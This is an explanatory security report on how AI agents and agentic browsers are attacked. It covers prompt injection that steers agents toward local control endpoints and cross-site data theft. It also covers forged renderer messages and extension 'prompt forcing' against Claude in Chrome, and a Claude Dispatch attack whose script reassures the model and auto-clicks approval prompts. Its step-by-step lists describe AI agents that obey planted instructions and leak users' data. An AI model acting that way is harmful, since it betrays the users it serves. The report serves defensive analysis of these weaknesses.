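The page inherits a local network address, and the Host header contains localhost because the request is going there. But the Origin header contains the attacker's site, so a server that compared it with Microsoft's list of two local addresses would refuse the connection. Microsoft's description of the script's origin as "whatever the agent navigated to" implies the same result.

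Yet the calculator opened, so something must have let the connection through. There are at least three possibilities.

The endpoint may not have checked the Origin header at all. Microsoft classifies the weakness as "Missing Origin Validation", a standard category that usually means there is no check. The excerpt of the endpoint's code in Microsoft's post shows no check either, although the excerpt may be shortened. The list of permitted origins also names no port, so an exact comparison would have rejected AutoGen Studio's own page, whose origin would be `http://localhost:8081`. Such a list might have belonged to the server's CORS settings, which browsers don't apply to WebSockets.

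Alternatively, the check may have existed but ignored the port, and the demonstration page may have been on localhost. Microsoft gives the page's address as attacker.example, but it also calls the demonstration "a controlled local proof of concept" and shows it on a single workstation. If the researchers served the page from another port on that computer, the browser would have sent a localhost origin, which the check would have accepted. The check would have rejected the same page on a public website.

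The comparison may also have looked only at the beginning of the header. An attacker could then have used a host name that starts with "localhost", as in the faulty CORS rule that GitHub's researchers found in another project. But this wouldn't explain how a page at attacker.example got through.

A missing check fits most of the published details, but it contradicts Microsoft's plain statement that the endpoint accepted only local origins. The Hacker News, which had the vulnerable code, repeats Microsoft's explanation but doesn't report testing it. Someone could settle the question by reading the complete endpoint as it stood before b047730, or by repeating the demonstration from a remote website and recording the Origin header that arrives.

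The seriousness of the flaw depends on whether there was a check. If there was none, the attacker could have used the developer's own browser just as well as the agent's, and AutoJack was ordinary cross-site WebSocket hijacking, like the attack on Cline's kanban server. The agent would only have been another way to get the page opened. If there was a check that ignored ports, the demonstrated attack may not work from a page on the open internet.

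Origin checks still work against script in a page when an agent is on the machine, provided that the server compares the whole origin. Developers who take Microsoft's explanation at face value might conclude otherwise. The dashboard of Aspire, another Microsoft developer tool, uses *WebSocketOriginValidator.cs* to test whether a WebSocket request came from the dashboard itself. This is stricter than accepting anything on localhost, because a page on a different local port would fail.

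### When the agent sends the request itself

Microsoft's argument holds for a different kind of attack, which its post groups with the first. The post's list of risky tools includes MultimodalWebSurfer, which operates a browser, but also a tool that fetches web pages and tools that execute code. Code that an agent runs can contact a local service without a browser, so browser rules don't apply to it.

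An attack through such a tool would go roughly like this:

1. The agent reads a page that contains planted text. The text claims, for example, that the agent needs information from a certain local address to finish its task.
2. The model treats the text as an instruction and calls its tool with that address.
3. The tool sends the request from 127.0.0.1. The Host header is correct, and the Origin header is either missing or has whatever value the code gives it.
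4. The service answers, and the tool passes the whole reply to the model. The model can use it to plan the next request or, if the planted text tells it to, send the contents to the attacker.

An Origin check can't reliably stop this. According to the Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation for its TypeScript library, the library's check rejects a bad Origin header but accepts a request without one, because MCP clients outside the browser don't send it. Legitimate command-line tools depend on that exception. A server could require the header on every request, but the agent's code could then supply an acceptable value.

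This route is much less reliable for the attacker, because the model may recognise the planted text, ignore it or misunderstand it, whereas a script in a page runs every time. Defences that detect prompt injection can help here, though they did nothing about the script in AutoJack.

The agent's tools also limit what an attack can do. A tool that only downloads pages can read a local dashboard, but it couldn't have carried out AutoJack because it can't open a WebSocket. An agent that can already run any command as the user doesn't need AutoGen Studio to start a program. Control endpoints matter most for agents between these extremes, whose tools can send requests but can't directly do what the endpoint can.

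The following table compares the two kinds of attack.

| Defence | Script in a page from another site | Request from the agent's own tool |
|---|---|---|
| CORS preflight | Stops many HTTP requests, but not WebSockets | No effect |
| Origin check against a full list of trusted origins | Works when the browser sends the header | Unreliable, since code can omit or choose the header |
| Host check | Stops DNS rebinding, but not a page that addresses localhost directly | No effect, since the tool uses the correct name |
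| Browser permission prompt | Works if the browser asks and nobody has granted permission in advance | Never appears |
| Secret token or login | Works if the page can't read the secret | Works only if the agent can't obtain or use the secret |
| Limit on which programs the endpoint can start | Reduces the damage | Reduces the damage |

The defense in the row on secrets works only if the agent can't get the secret. Since its 2025 fix, MCP Inspector has protected the functions that can start programs with a token that changes at each launch. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, the server also inserts this token into the Inspector's main page on every load so that bookmarks keep working. A script on another site can't read that page, but a fetching tool on the same computer might be able to, unless some other check blocks it, and the agent would then have the token. Storing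 a token in a file causes the same problem if the agent can read the user's files.

Hiding the secret from the model isn't always enough either. Mudryi and colleagues explain that Browser Use, a popular open-source browsing agent, gives the model a placeholder in place of each password. If the model's chosen action contains the placeholder, the software inserts the real password before carrying out the action. Planted text may still get the model to use the placeholder in the wrong place. An agent whose software automatically attaches a valid login token to local requests would be a confused deputy with a similar weakness.

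A browsing agent can also get past Origin checks without writing any code. An attacker could plant text telling the agent to open the local service's dashboard and click the buttons there. Because the dashboard would be loaded from localhost, its requests would have the right Origin and Host headers and would look like normal use to the server. If the dashboard requires a login, this works only when the agent's browser is logged in or the agent can log in itself.

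### Have attackers led an agent to a local address?

There seems to be no confirmed public case from 2025 or 2026 in which planted text made an agent use its own tools to command a control endpoint on its machine. In AutoJack, a script in the page made the connection, so it isn't such a case.

The nearest published work is a study by Mudryi and colleagues, who examined the source code of Browser Use. They report that untrusted web content could take control of the agent and make it reveal login details, and they built a working demonstration of this. They also found a way around the agent's domain validation, the check on which sites it may visit, and the project disclosed that flaw as a numbered vulnerability. A user who restricts an agent to a few trusted sites would expect it to stay away from local addresses too, so a flaw in the restriction could remove that protection.

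Together, these findings show that web content can steer an agent and that a rule limiting where the agent may go can fail. An attack on a local endpoint would have to steer the agent and, if the agent has such a rule, get around it. A July 2026 flaw in OpenClaw's browser control also let callers get around such a rule, but only if they already had some permissions, and the author of a web page has none.

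## How do agents inside the browser weaken the separation between websites?

An agentic browser has a built-in or added AI agent that reads the user's pages and acts on them, for example by filling in a form. The agent can often use websites where the user is logged in, in which case an attacker who can steer it doesn't need a local control endpoint. The same-origin policy still stops one site's scripts from reading another site's pages. But the agent handles pages much as the user does, and the policy doesn't stop either of them from copying text from one site into another.

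### How planted text moves data between sites

Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe an attack that relies on a frame, which is an area of a web page that displays a page from another address:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which displays a page from another site, such as the user's bank, in a frame.
2. The user asks the agent to summarize what is on the screen.
3. The agent's software gives the model the text of both pages. The attacker's text tells the agent to include the framed page in its summary and to type the summary into a form.
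4. The model treats this text as part of its instructions, and the agent fills in the form.
5. The form submits itself and sends the bank details to the attacker.

A script on the attacker's page could submit a form, but the browser wouldn't let it read the frame. The agent reads the frame instead. No step breaks a rule the browser enforces, because the agent has access to both pages and the form belongs to the attacker's page.

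This version of the attack is hard to use against a real bank because it works only if the bank's page allows other sites to frame it and the browser sends the user's login cookie to the frame. The reverse attack is more worrying, since a malicious advertisement in a frame could steal the contents of the page around it.

The same-origin policy blocks a forbidden read every time, but a model's response depends on how the attacker words the text, and the attacker can try many versions. If planted text worked once in a hundred attempts, an advertisement read by 50,000 agents would succeed about 500 times. Roesner and Kohlbrenner conclude that when an agent can read across sites and act on what it reads, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

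That resistance was weak in two open-source products. In *Site Isolation is Dead*, a paper from the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Lee, Keum and colleagues planted text in websites that the agents used for 100 everyday tasks, telling the agent to go to another address. The planted instructions worked in 89 percent of attempts on BrowserOS, an agentic browser, and 52 percent on Nanobrowser, an extension that adds an agent to Chrome. Instructions that required several actions in a row consistently failed in the researchers' trials, and the bank attack needs more than one action.

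The researchers then stopped page text from influencing the agent's plans and had a second model check each action, and no attack succeeded. However, the researchers had adapted their planted text only to the products' original defences, not to the new check, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Tests on seven browsers

Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. They built harmless test sites and asked each agent to read them, combine information from them and type into them. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas appears twice in the results because its Agent Mode gives the agent more power.

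| Browser and agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types text when the user asks | Types text when the page asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in Auto Browse mode | No |
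| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |

The theft needs an agent that can read across sites and type into pages. Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude in Chrome and Comet could all do both. The researchers carried out the full theft only on Atlas, where it worked from the frame to the page around it and from the page to the frame. On the other three, they didn't find planted text that the model would obey, but they weren't trying to develop sophisticated attacks.

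For the last column of the table, the researchers asked each agent to do what the page instructed. Any agent that complied was partly following the researchers' request, so the test was easier than a real attack. That may be why OpenAI declined their report, saying it lacked a complete prompt injection attack. The objection is reasonable, but the experiment still shows that once the model accepted the page's instructions, nothing else in Atlas stopped the data from leaving.

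Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers call thoughtful responses. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox had not replied when the paper came out, more than 60 days after the researchers notified them.

Some agents could access more than the text on the screen. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude in Chrome read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude in Chrome could also run its own scripts in any page or frame, because it is an extension with access to every site. In an April 2026 summary of their work, Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against Claude in Chrome for this reason.

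When the user clicked a button to summarize a page, Firefox by design sent its agent's model only the text of the outer page, without any frames. Copilot could read every open tab but could not type into a page, so planted text had no obvious way to make it send anything out. These limits hold even if the model is fooled, but they rule out much of what people want an agent to do.

An attacker can sometimes mislead an agent without planting instructions. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on what they had read on earlier sites when answering later questions. If a user once visited a fake bank site with the agent on, the agent might later give them the fake site's phone number as the bank's.

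### Old web attacks in a new form

In January 2026, *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from the security company Trail of Bits, described successful attacks on several agentic browsers. It doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so readers can't match its results with the table above.

Trail of Bits divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

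- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state
- third-party servers, usually the ones that run the language model
- browsing origins, meaning the websites that hold the user's private data
- the external network, which includes the attacker's pages and documents

An attack moves data between zones that should be separate. To steal private data, for example, the attacker gets planted text from the external network into the chat context. The agent then fetches the data from a browsing origin and includes it in a request to an address the attacker can observe. Data can also flow from the chat context to the user's websites. In one test, planted text made the agent open a login link that silently signed the user in to the attacker's account, where the user might enter something private.

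Trail of Bits compares these attacks with two older ones. The first is cross-site scripting, in which a website displays an attacker's text and the browser runs it as a script. In the agent version, the company sent a user a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked the agent to summarize the page or the latest message, the agent followed the instructions in the message and leaked contact names or parts of other messages. The user never had to visit a malicious site, and the data came from the same site as the planted text, so a rule about separate origins would not have stopped the agent from reading it.

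Attacks on agentic browsers can resemble cross-site request forgery. The browser attaches the user's cookies to the agent's requests, so text planted on one site can make the agent fetch private data from another site where the user is logged in.

The harm is similar, but the established defenses don't work as well for agents. Websites prevent most cross-site scripting by converting special characters so that the browser displays the text instead of running it. Language models have no equally reliable way to mark text as data. Many sites prevent forged requests by putting a secret code in each form, which an attacker's page can't read, but an agent that opens the genuine form will submit the code with it.

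Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. After reading one site, the agent could contact only that site, and after reading several, it could contact none. This would block most of the thefts above, but it would also block a task that Lee and colleagues use to introduce BrowserOS, in which the agent reads a news article in one tab and emails a summary through Gmail in another.

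### Giving the agent orders through a browser bug

In Lee and colleagues' main attacks, the attacker sends the agent a command through the same internal channel as the user's requests, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model that a web page's text is an instruction.

Chromium, the open-source code behind Chrome and many other browsers, shows each website in a separate process called a renderer. This separation, known as site isolation, contains the damage when a page exploits a bug to take over its renderer. In an ordinary browser, the attacker needs a second bug to reach other sites. In an agentic browser, they may be able to use the agent instead:

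1. The agent visits the attacker's page, which exploits a memory bug and takes over its renderer.
2. The renderer sends an internal message to the agent's background program, in the format that the browser's task panel uses for the user's requests.
3. The background program passes the message to the model without checking who sent it.
4. The agent carries out the attacker's task on any site it can use.

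This attack worked on eight of the nine products the researchers examined (two open-source browsers and seven extensions). The exception, WebPilot, can only summarize pages. A second attack, which requested the agent's stored data, succeeded on all nine. It obtained the secret key for the user's language model account from seven products, and names and email addresses from the other two.

Forged user requests also worked for tasks with several steps, where planted text had failed. In one demonstration, BrowserOS opened a website for submitting academic papers, downloaded the user's unpublished paper and sent its abstract to the attacker.

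The background program could have detected the forgery because Chromium's main process attaches the sender's true origin to each internal message, and a hijacked renderer can't change it. The developers didn't use this label, much as the developers of Cline's kanban server and other local services didn't use the Origin header.

The title "Site Isolation is Dead" is strong, because the paper's attacks require a hijacked renderer. The researchers demonstrated them on an old version of Chromium with two known bugs, so a fully updated browser would have withstood that demonstration. But by the paper's count, a new flaw that let attackers run code in a Chrome renderer appeared at least once every two months, on average, from 2023 to 2025. Trail of Bits says many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on Chromium's security fixes, which gives attackers time to exploit bugs that Chrome's developers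 have already fixed.

After the researchers reported the problem, BrowserOS replaced an internal channel with a local control endpoint. Its task panel now sends the user's requests over HTTP to an MCP server on the user's computer. The researchers found that a web page could forge these requests too and no longer needed a memory bug to do so, which made the attack easier.

### What vendors have changed

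Browser vendors have put much of their effort into making models resist planted text. Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) describes how researchers planted instructions in images that Comet's agent read, and reported the problem to Perplexity in October 2025. In June 2026, the security company LayerX still got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to bypass their safeguards, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Claude in Chrome, which left its test phase in August, has built-in defences against prompt injection.

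Some vendors also restrict which sites the agent can access. Anthropic blocks its agent from sensitive sites such as banks, and Google limits Chrome's agent to a set of origins related to the user's task. Google's limit resembles the same-origin policy more than the other measures do, because it restricts the agent even after an attacker has fooled the model. But Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a malicious page can influence the decision.

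Neither kind of defence addresses an attacker who can pose as the user. In 2026, researchers repeatedly found that browser extensions could do this.

### Commands from another extension

Extensions are small programs that users add to a browser, such as ad blockers. Claude in Chrome is an extension. According to CyberScoop, LayerX found that any other extension, even one without special permissions, could give it hidden instructions. The newsletter article *open sesame* describes a demonstration in which such an extension made Claude share a file from the user's Google Drive with an outsider and summarize private emails.

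Anthropic responded on 6 May 2026 with version 1.0.70, which asked for the user's permission before sensitive actions. Within three hours, LayerX got around this check by switching Claude to a mode called "Act without asking". SecurityWeek reported that this worked because the update had not fixed the root cause, and that the user was not told about the switch.

In July, another security company, Manifold, published details of a related flaw in Claude in Chrome. The extension waited for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks, but Constantin (2026) writes in *AI agent security* that it never checked whether the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Browsers label each click as coming from the user or from a script, so here too the receiving software could have checked the label. Udinmwen (2026) reports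 in *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* that Manifold had warned Anthropic several times.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) covers BragJack, a set of attacks by Gal Weizman of Forever Security on Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome. In each product, the part of the agent inside the browser accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as gemini.google.com for Chrome. An extension with two common permissions could insert code into that page and send commands from there. It could control the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could instead read local files and turn on the camera and microphone.

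Google fixed its part in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. The findings on the other three rely on Forever Security's account, and nobody has reported a real attack. Weizman calls this technique "prompt forcing", and Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, contrasts it with prompt injection. In prompt forcing, the extension supplies the agent's entire instructions, so training a model to treat web page text as untrusted doesn't prevent the attack.

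### Claude Dispatch

BragJack mostly affects agents inside the browser. In November 2026, Weizman published an attack that started in the browser and ended with a program running on the user's computer. It targeted Claude Desktop, an Anthropic app whose agent can run commands and edit files. The app's Dispatch feature lets people send it tasks from their phone.

Weizman, in *ThisBash Escape*, reports that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary logged-in session on the claude.ai website, although The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the site showed no link to it. An extension with permission to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send tasks in the user's name. The user had to be logged in to both the website and the app, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the app open. The test went as follows:

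1. A script on the user's claude.ai page opened Dispatch and asked Claude to install a software package.
2. Claude hesitated because it didn't recognise the package. The script sent a reassuring reply, which Claude took to be from the user.
3. Claude asked for approval before acting. The request appeared on the same web page, where the script clicked any "Allow" button once a second.
4. Claude Desktop installed the package, which opened the computer's calculator.

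The model's caution and the approval step both depended on the user being the one talking to the model. An approval window in the desktop app would have been harder for the extension to reach.

Weizman ran the test with the browser and the app on one computer. He says that because Dispatch connects devices, an extension on a home computer could also reach Claude Desktop on a work laptop if both used the same Claude account, but he has not demonstrated this. Forever Security, which sells protection for company computers and so has an interest in the scenario, says it has seen personal accounts set up this way on its customers' machines.

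Forever Security reported the flaw to Anthropic on 14 May. By the researchers' account, Anthropic accepted it as valid on 19 May and closed the report as a duplicate of a problem it had already found. On 13 October, Anthropic told them it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The flaw still worked when Weizman published on 4 November. According to Anthropic's help page, updated around the end of October, Dispatch was closed to new users and some existing subscribers "can keep using it for now." The page did not mention retirement.

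In *Forever Security Showed a Browser Extension Could Use Claude Dispatch*, Duggan (2026) found no further statement from Anthropic as of 6 November and could not tell whether the company had changed Dispatch since Weizman's post. Weizman says extensions can also carry out the attack through Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork sessions, but his article contains no test of either. If he is right, retiring Dispatch will remove only one of several routes for the attack.

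### Why closing the port is not enough

The extension in the Dispatch attack used the claude.ai website, and Anthropic's service passed the task to the desktop app, just as it would have passed on a task from the user's phone. Because the extension never connected to a port on the user's computer, neither a firewall that blocks incoming connections nor an Origin check on a local server would have stopped it. Even an Origin check on Anthropic's servers would presumably have allowed the request, because the script ran on a genuine claude.ai page.

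Weizman argues that being logged in to a website doesn't prove that the user authorised a particular command on their computer. OpenClaw's gateway had a similar flaw because it treated a connection from loopback as a sign that it came from the user. In both cases, the software used the route a command had taken to decide who had sent it. A vendor can therefore remove every local port from its product and still have this weakness in its online service.

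An attacker who controls a browser extension starts from a much stronger position than one who has only a web page. The user has to install the extension, or already have one that turns malicious through an update or has a flaw the attacker can exploit. Depending on its permissions, the extension may already be able to read the user's email and act on websites in their name. The seriousness of each attack therefore depends on how much the agent adds to what the extension could already do.

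| What the attacker has | What they can already do | What the agent may add |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a web page | Nothing outside that page | Reading and acting on other sites, if the model obeys the text |
| A web page and a renderer bug | Control the process that shows the page | Reading and acting on other sites, and access to the agent's stored data |
| An extension without special permissions | Very little on other sites | Access to email and files through Claude in Chrome, in LayerX's demonstration |
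| An extension that can run scripts on claude.ai | Read and use the Claude website as the user | Running programs on the user's computer through Dispatch |

By this measure, the LayerX flaw was especially serious, because it gave a nearly powerless extension access to private email. The Dispatch attack needed a more powerful extension, but it let that extension act outside the browser.

A web page can sometimes gain an extension's advantages through a flaw in a site that the agent trusts. The certification company AI CERTs describes an attack called ShadowPrompt, in which a malicious page loaded a CAPTCHA (a puzzle for telling people from bots) in a frame. A flaw in the CAPTCHA let the page run its own script inside an origin that Claude's extension trusted. The extension then accepted the script's message as a request from the user, who hadn't clicked on anything or installed anything from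 the attacker.

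## Can browsers block web pages from reaching local services?

Unlike the Dispatch attack, which used no local port, the attacks on MCP Inspector, Cline's kanban server and OpenClaw's gateway all depended on a browser connecting to one. A browser that refused such connections would have protected all three, along with every badly written local service that researchers have not yet examined. Chrome, Edge and Firefox now offer partial protection through a feature called Local Network Access, which asks the user for permission before a public website can connect to a local address.

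### When the browser asks

The feature sorts network addresses into three groups, which MDN's *Local network access* defines by who can reach them:

- **Loopback** addresses, such as 127.0.0.1, lead back to the same computer.
- **Local** addresses, such as 192.168.0.1, work only inside one network. Home routers and printers have them.
- **Public** addresses work from anywhere on the internet.

The browser checks the numerical address that a host name resolves to. If that address is in one of the ranges reserved for private use, the destination counts as local (Google, 2025), so an attacker can't hide a loopback address behind an ordinary-looking name.

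A page needs permission to contact a more private group than its own. This applies to a public website that contacts a local or loopback address, and to a site on the local network that contacts loopback. In Chrome, the process goes like this:

1. The user opens a news site, which comes from a public address. A script on the page tries to contact port 9000 on the user's computer.
2. Chrome sees that the destination is loopback and the page is public.
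3. If the page arrived over plain HTTP, Chrome refuses the request without telling the user.
4. If the page arrived over HTTPS and the user hasn't already made a decision about this site, Chrome shows a prompt. University of Illinois' *Google Chrome Local Network Access Permission* gives the wording as "Look for and connect to any device on your local network."
5. If the user clicks "Allow", the request goes ahead. If they click "Block", it fails, and the local service never receives the command.

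This is a big improvement on CORS, which in its simple form lets the command through and only hides the reply.

Firefox differs at the third step. Maya (2026), a Firefox engineer, said in a talk at the FOSDEM conference that Firefox also shows the prompt on plain HTTP pages, because Mozilla first wanted to learn how many sites a refusal would break.

An advertisement in a frame can't ask for the permission unless the page around it allows it to. That helps against an attacker who has only bought an ad, but an ad that runs as a script directly in the page counts as part of the page.

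Chrome initially used a single permission for local and loopback addresses. *Intent to Ship* (Chao, 2026) announced separate permissions, which Firefox already had. A user who lets a website find their printer therefore no longer also lets it contact their AI agent. The permissions don't distinguish between ports or programs, so a user who lets a site talk to one helper program on their computer also lets it try to reach the agent's gateway.

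### The earlier design, which asked the device

Google's previous attempt was called Private Network Access. It had two parts.

In September 2021, Chrome 94 began blocking public pages loaded over plain HTTP from contacting private addresses. A trial let affected sites opt out temporarily. Google's *Private Network Access update* records that the trial was extended to Chrome 113 and then to Chrome 116. Sites found the rule hard to meet because browsers normally stop an HTTPS page from loading anything over plain HTTP, which they call mixed content. A site that switched to HTTPS could therefore lose contact with a printer that supported only HTTP, and a printer can't easily get the certificate it needs for HTTPS.

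The second part was a special preflight. Before sending a page's request to a private address, Chrome would check whether the device accepted requests from the public internet, and would send the request only if the device gave the right reply. This would protect neglected software even if its developer had never thought about websites, and the user would have no decision to make.

But the same rule would have cut off every legitimate device until its manufacturer updated it. According to Google's *Private Network Access*, Chrome had shown developers warnings about failed preflights since version 104 and was due to start blocking those requests in version 130. In February 2025, after about four years of trials, Google proposed Local Network Access instead.

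The new design needs no change to the device because the user approves local requests instead of the device. Once the user has approved, Chrome also relaxes the mixed-content rule for those requests. Thompson (2025), in *Intent to Ship*, reports mixed feedback from web developers, some of whom disliked the extra burden of a prompt. The change also has a security drawback, because the developer of a local service knows whether it is meant to receive requests from websites, but the user often doesn't.

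### What each browser covers in December 2026

A page can contact a local address in several ways, and browser makers have had to add the check to each. It can send ordinary requests, such as those made by a script or those that load images or frames. It can also use WebTransport, a newer alternative to WebSockets, or WebRTC, which carries video calls and other direct connections between devices.

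| Browser | In February 2026 | Ordinary requests now | WebSockets now | WebTransport now | WebRTC now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Prompt for ordinary requests only | Prompt | Prompt since version 147 | Prompt since version 147 | No launch announced |
| Edge | Same as Chrome | Prompt | Prompt, by a software vendor's account | Probably the same as Chrome | No launch announced |
| Firefox | Prompt for users with strict tracking protection | Prompt for all desktop users since version 153 | Prompt since version 154 | No launch announced | No launch announced |
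| Safari | No prompt | No prompt | No prompt, but HTTPS pages can't open insecure connections | No prompt | No prompt |

WebSockets are the type of connection that matters most for agents. According to Google's *Chrome 147* (2026), on 7 April 2026 Chrome began asking users for permission before a page could open a WebSocket to a local service, about six months after it did so for ordinary requests. Google had delayed the change several times to give developers time to prepare.

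Luz published the ClawJacked attack during that gap, when any website visited in Chrome could open a WebSocket to OpenClaw's gateway without the user seeing anything. The attack on Cline's kanban server also used WebSockets, but Oasis Security published it in May. By then, a victim with up-to-date Chrome should have seen a prompt before the page could read their tasks.

The evidence for Edge is weaker. Edge is built on Chromium, the same underlying code as Chrome. *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* (2026), a guide from Visualware, which sells network tests, reports that Chromium-based browsers apply the WebSocket check.

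Firefox took longer to check WebSocket connections. Luz wrote in February that Firefox 147 already did so for users with strict tracking protection, but Mozilla's engineers contradict this. Maya's plan scheduled the WebSocket check for some time after version 150, and smayya's entry in Mozilla's bug tracker, *Enable LNA Restrictions for Websockets*, shows it going live only in version 154.

LWN's *Firefox 150 released* (2026) notes that Mozilla announced the basic feature for all users in April and then removed the announcement. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout on desktop, with Android to follow. Mozilla's *Firefox Release Notes* (2026) confirm that the restrictions became the default for everyone on 21 July, and Brinkmann (2026) reports that the WebSocket prompt arrived on 18 August. Mozilla's notes from November, *Firefox Beta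 and Developer Edition Release Notes* (2026) and *See what landed recently in Firefox Nightly!* (2026), list no extension of the restrictions to WebTransport or WebRTC.

Luz calls Safari the strictest of the four because it blocks insecure WebSockets from HTTPS pages even when they connect to loopback, which Chrome and Firefox allow. But attackers can avoid this mixed-content rule by serving their pages over plain HTTP, and Safari doesn't prompt the user for permission. Reno (2023) opened a task for Safari's developers to add this feature, *Implement Local Network Access*, in January 2023. The task originally covered the feature's predecessor and was still open in August 2026.

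WebRTC remains the main gap in browsers that ask for permission before a page can reach local services. *Intent to Prototype* (Chromestatus, 2025), Google's notice of work to close that gap, gave no target version. WebRTC's *LNA*, a change to the shared WebRTC code, added a way to ask for the permission, but Google has not announced a launch. WebRTC is probably less useful for attacking most control endpoints because they expect HTTP or WebSocket messages, although Google's notice lists forged requests to local devices among the risks.

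Google has also had to close less obvious routes. Chrome 147 added the check to frames that a site's background script redirects to a local address. Chrome Platform Status describes a later change that covers Background Fetch, a feature for long downloads that sites could use to avoid the check. OpenClaw's developers similarly had to fix their Origin checks one route at a time, but when Google closes a route in Chrome, it closes it for every local service on the user's computer.

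### What the feature does against DNS rebinding

DNS rebinding gives the attacker's page and the local program the same host name, but Local Network Access compares IP addresses. These still differ because the page came from a public address and its second request goes to 127.0.0.1.

Chrome should block the basic attack without prompting the user. The attacker has to serve the page over plain HTTP, because a local program has no certificate for the attacker's host name, and Chrome refuses local requests from plain HTTP pages. Google ran a temporary trial that let sites opt out of the HTTPS requirement, but those sites still needed the user's permission. Firefox asks the user whether to allow the request, and Safari has no such check.

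*Local Network Access Standard*, a master's thesis at Radboud University (van Ieperen, 2026), concludes that the prompts effectively mitigate traditional DNS rebinding but are weaker against adversaries who coordinate a website with something else they control. *State of DNS rebinding in 2023*, from the security company Fox-IT, described two potential ways around the standard's predecessor.

### How often pages contact local addresses

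Google has published several measurements, which count page loads or visits, not websites.

| Year | What Google counted | Share of page loads or visits |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Requests that the preflight would affect | About 1 percent at most |
| 2021 | Plain HTTP pages on public sites contacting private addresses | About 0.1 percent at most |
| 2025 | Pages whose local requests the new HTTPS and mixed-content rules might break | 0.004 percent at most |
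| 2026 | WebSocket connections to local or loopback addresses | About 0.1 percent |

The 2021 figures come from two messages to Safari's developers, both titled *Request for opinion*, one by Rigoudy (2021) and another on the preflight. A weekly pattern in the second message suggests that people mostly use such pages at work. Thompson gives the 2025 estimate, and the latest figure is from *Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026), the discussion of Chrome's WebSocket launch.

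At 0.1 percent, someone who opens 100 pages a day would encounter a local WebSocket connection about once every ten days. In practice, some people surely encounter them daily at work and others never do.

Chao, who reported the WebSocket figure, thinks fraud detection inflates it. Some websites try to open local connections to see which programs are running on a visitor's computer. Maya gives Citibank as an example and says its site has apparently done this for years.

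The largest known case was tracking by Meta and Yandex, which researchers disclosed in June 2025. The companies' Android apps listened on local ports, and their analytics scripts on ordinary websites sent cookie data to those ports, which let the apps link a person's browsing to their identity. According to Maya, close to 5.8 million sites contained Meta's script and about 3 million contained Yandex's, but a script could connect only if the visitor had the right app. Meta used WebRTC to send the data, so the missing WebRTC check can be exploited in practice when the attacker also has a program on the device.

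### People who click "allow"

Many of the prompts that people see come from sites they trust, although legitimate local connections are rare enough that a prompt from an unfamiliar site ought to stand out. Maya says the prompt on Citibank's site alarmed some Firefox users. Others saw prompts on Reddit and Discord, which check whether the visitor is online by requesting a public file. When something on the network diverted that request to a local address, Firefox asked the user to allow a local connection that the site had not tried to make.

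Topedia's *Chromium 141 is coming, SharePoint admins should act before October 2025* (2025) warns that users who refuse the prompt on Microsoft's OneDrive and SharePoint lose offline features and some speed. People who click "Allow" to keep their work files available may well do the same on the next site that shows the prompt. Early versions of Firefox remembered an answer for only an hour, and Mozilla planned to extend this to 24 hours so that people wouldn't have to answer so often.

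Some software makers avoid the problem by telling users to turn the protection off. *Mozilla Firefox*, a setup page from the programming-tools maker Qt, tells users to set Firefox's main switch for the feature to "false", which removes the prompt for every website, including an attacker's.

Maya acknowledged in his talk that the prompt depends on "an untrained eye" to make the right decision. The prompt shows which site is requesting access, but a user who doesn't know that their coding assistant runs a server can't judge what the site might do with that access. Once the user allows a site, any script on its pages can use the permission, including one an attacker has inserted.

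Companies can decide for their employees which sites may reach local services. In Chrome, an administrator can list sites that may connect without a prompt, and an asterisk in that list allows every site, as Chrome did before the feature existed. Mozilla offers a policy that skips the checks for chosen domains. University of Illinois' *How do I edit Google Chrome Local Network Access Permissions?* (2025) says that people with managed computers may never see the prompt because an administrator has already decided.

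The same controls can make a company safer than the default settings do. Administrators can block particular sites from making local network requests in Chrome, and Microsoft lists an Edge policy that denies all such requests. A company whose employees don't need websites to make local connections could use the Edge policy so that employees don't have to decide which requests to allow.

### Connections that cause no prompt

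Neither Chrome nor Firefox applies the check when the whole browser window navigates to a local address. People need this exception to open their router's settings page, and many programs need it for logins. For example, a command-line tool may open a login page that then redirects the browser to a local port where the tool is waiting for the result. Mozilla applied the check to these redirects in test versions of Firefox, but this broke some logins, so Mozilla made the same exception as Google.

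Submitting an ordinary form moves the window to the form's destination, so the exception presumably lets a hostile page send forged commands to a local service without causing a prompt. The user would, however, see the window change.

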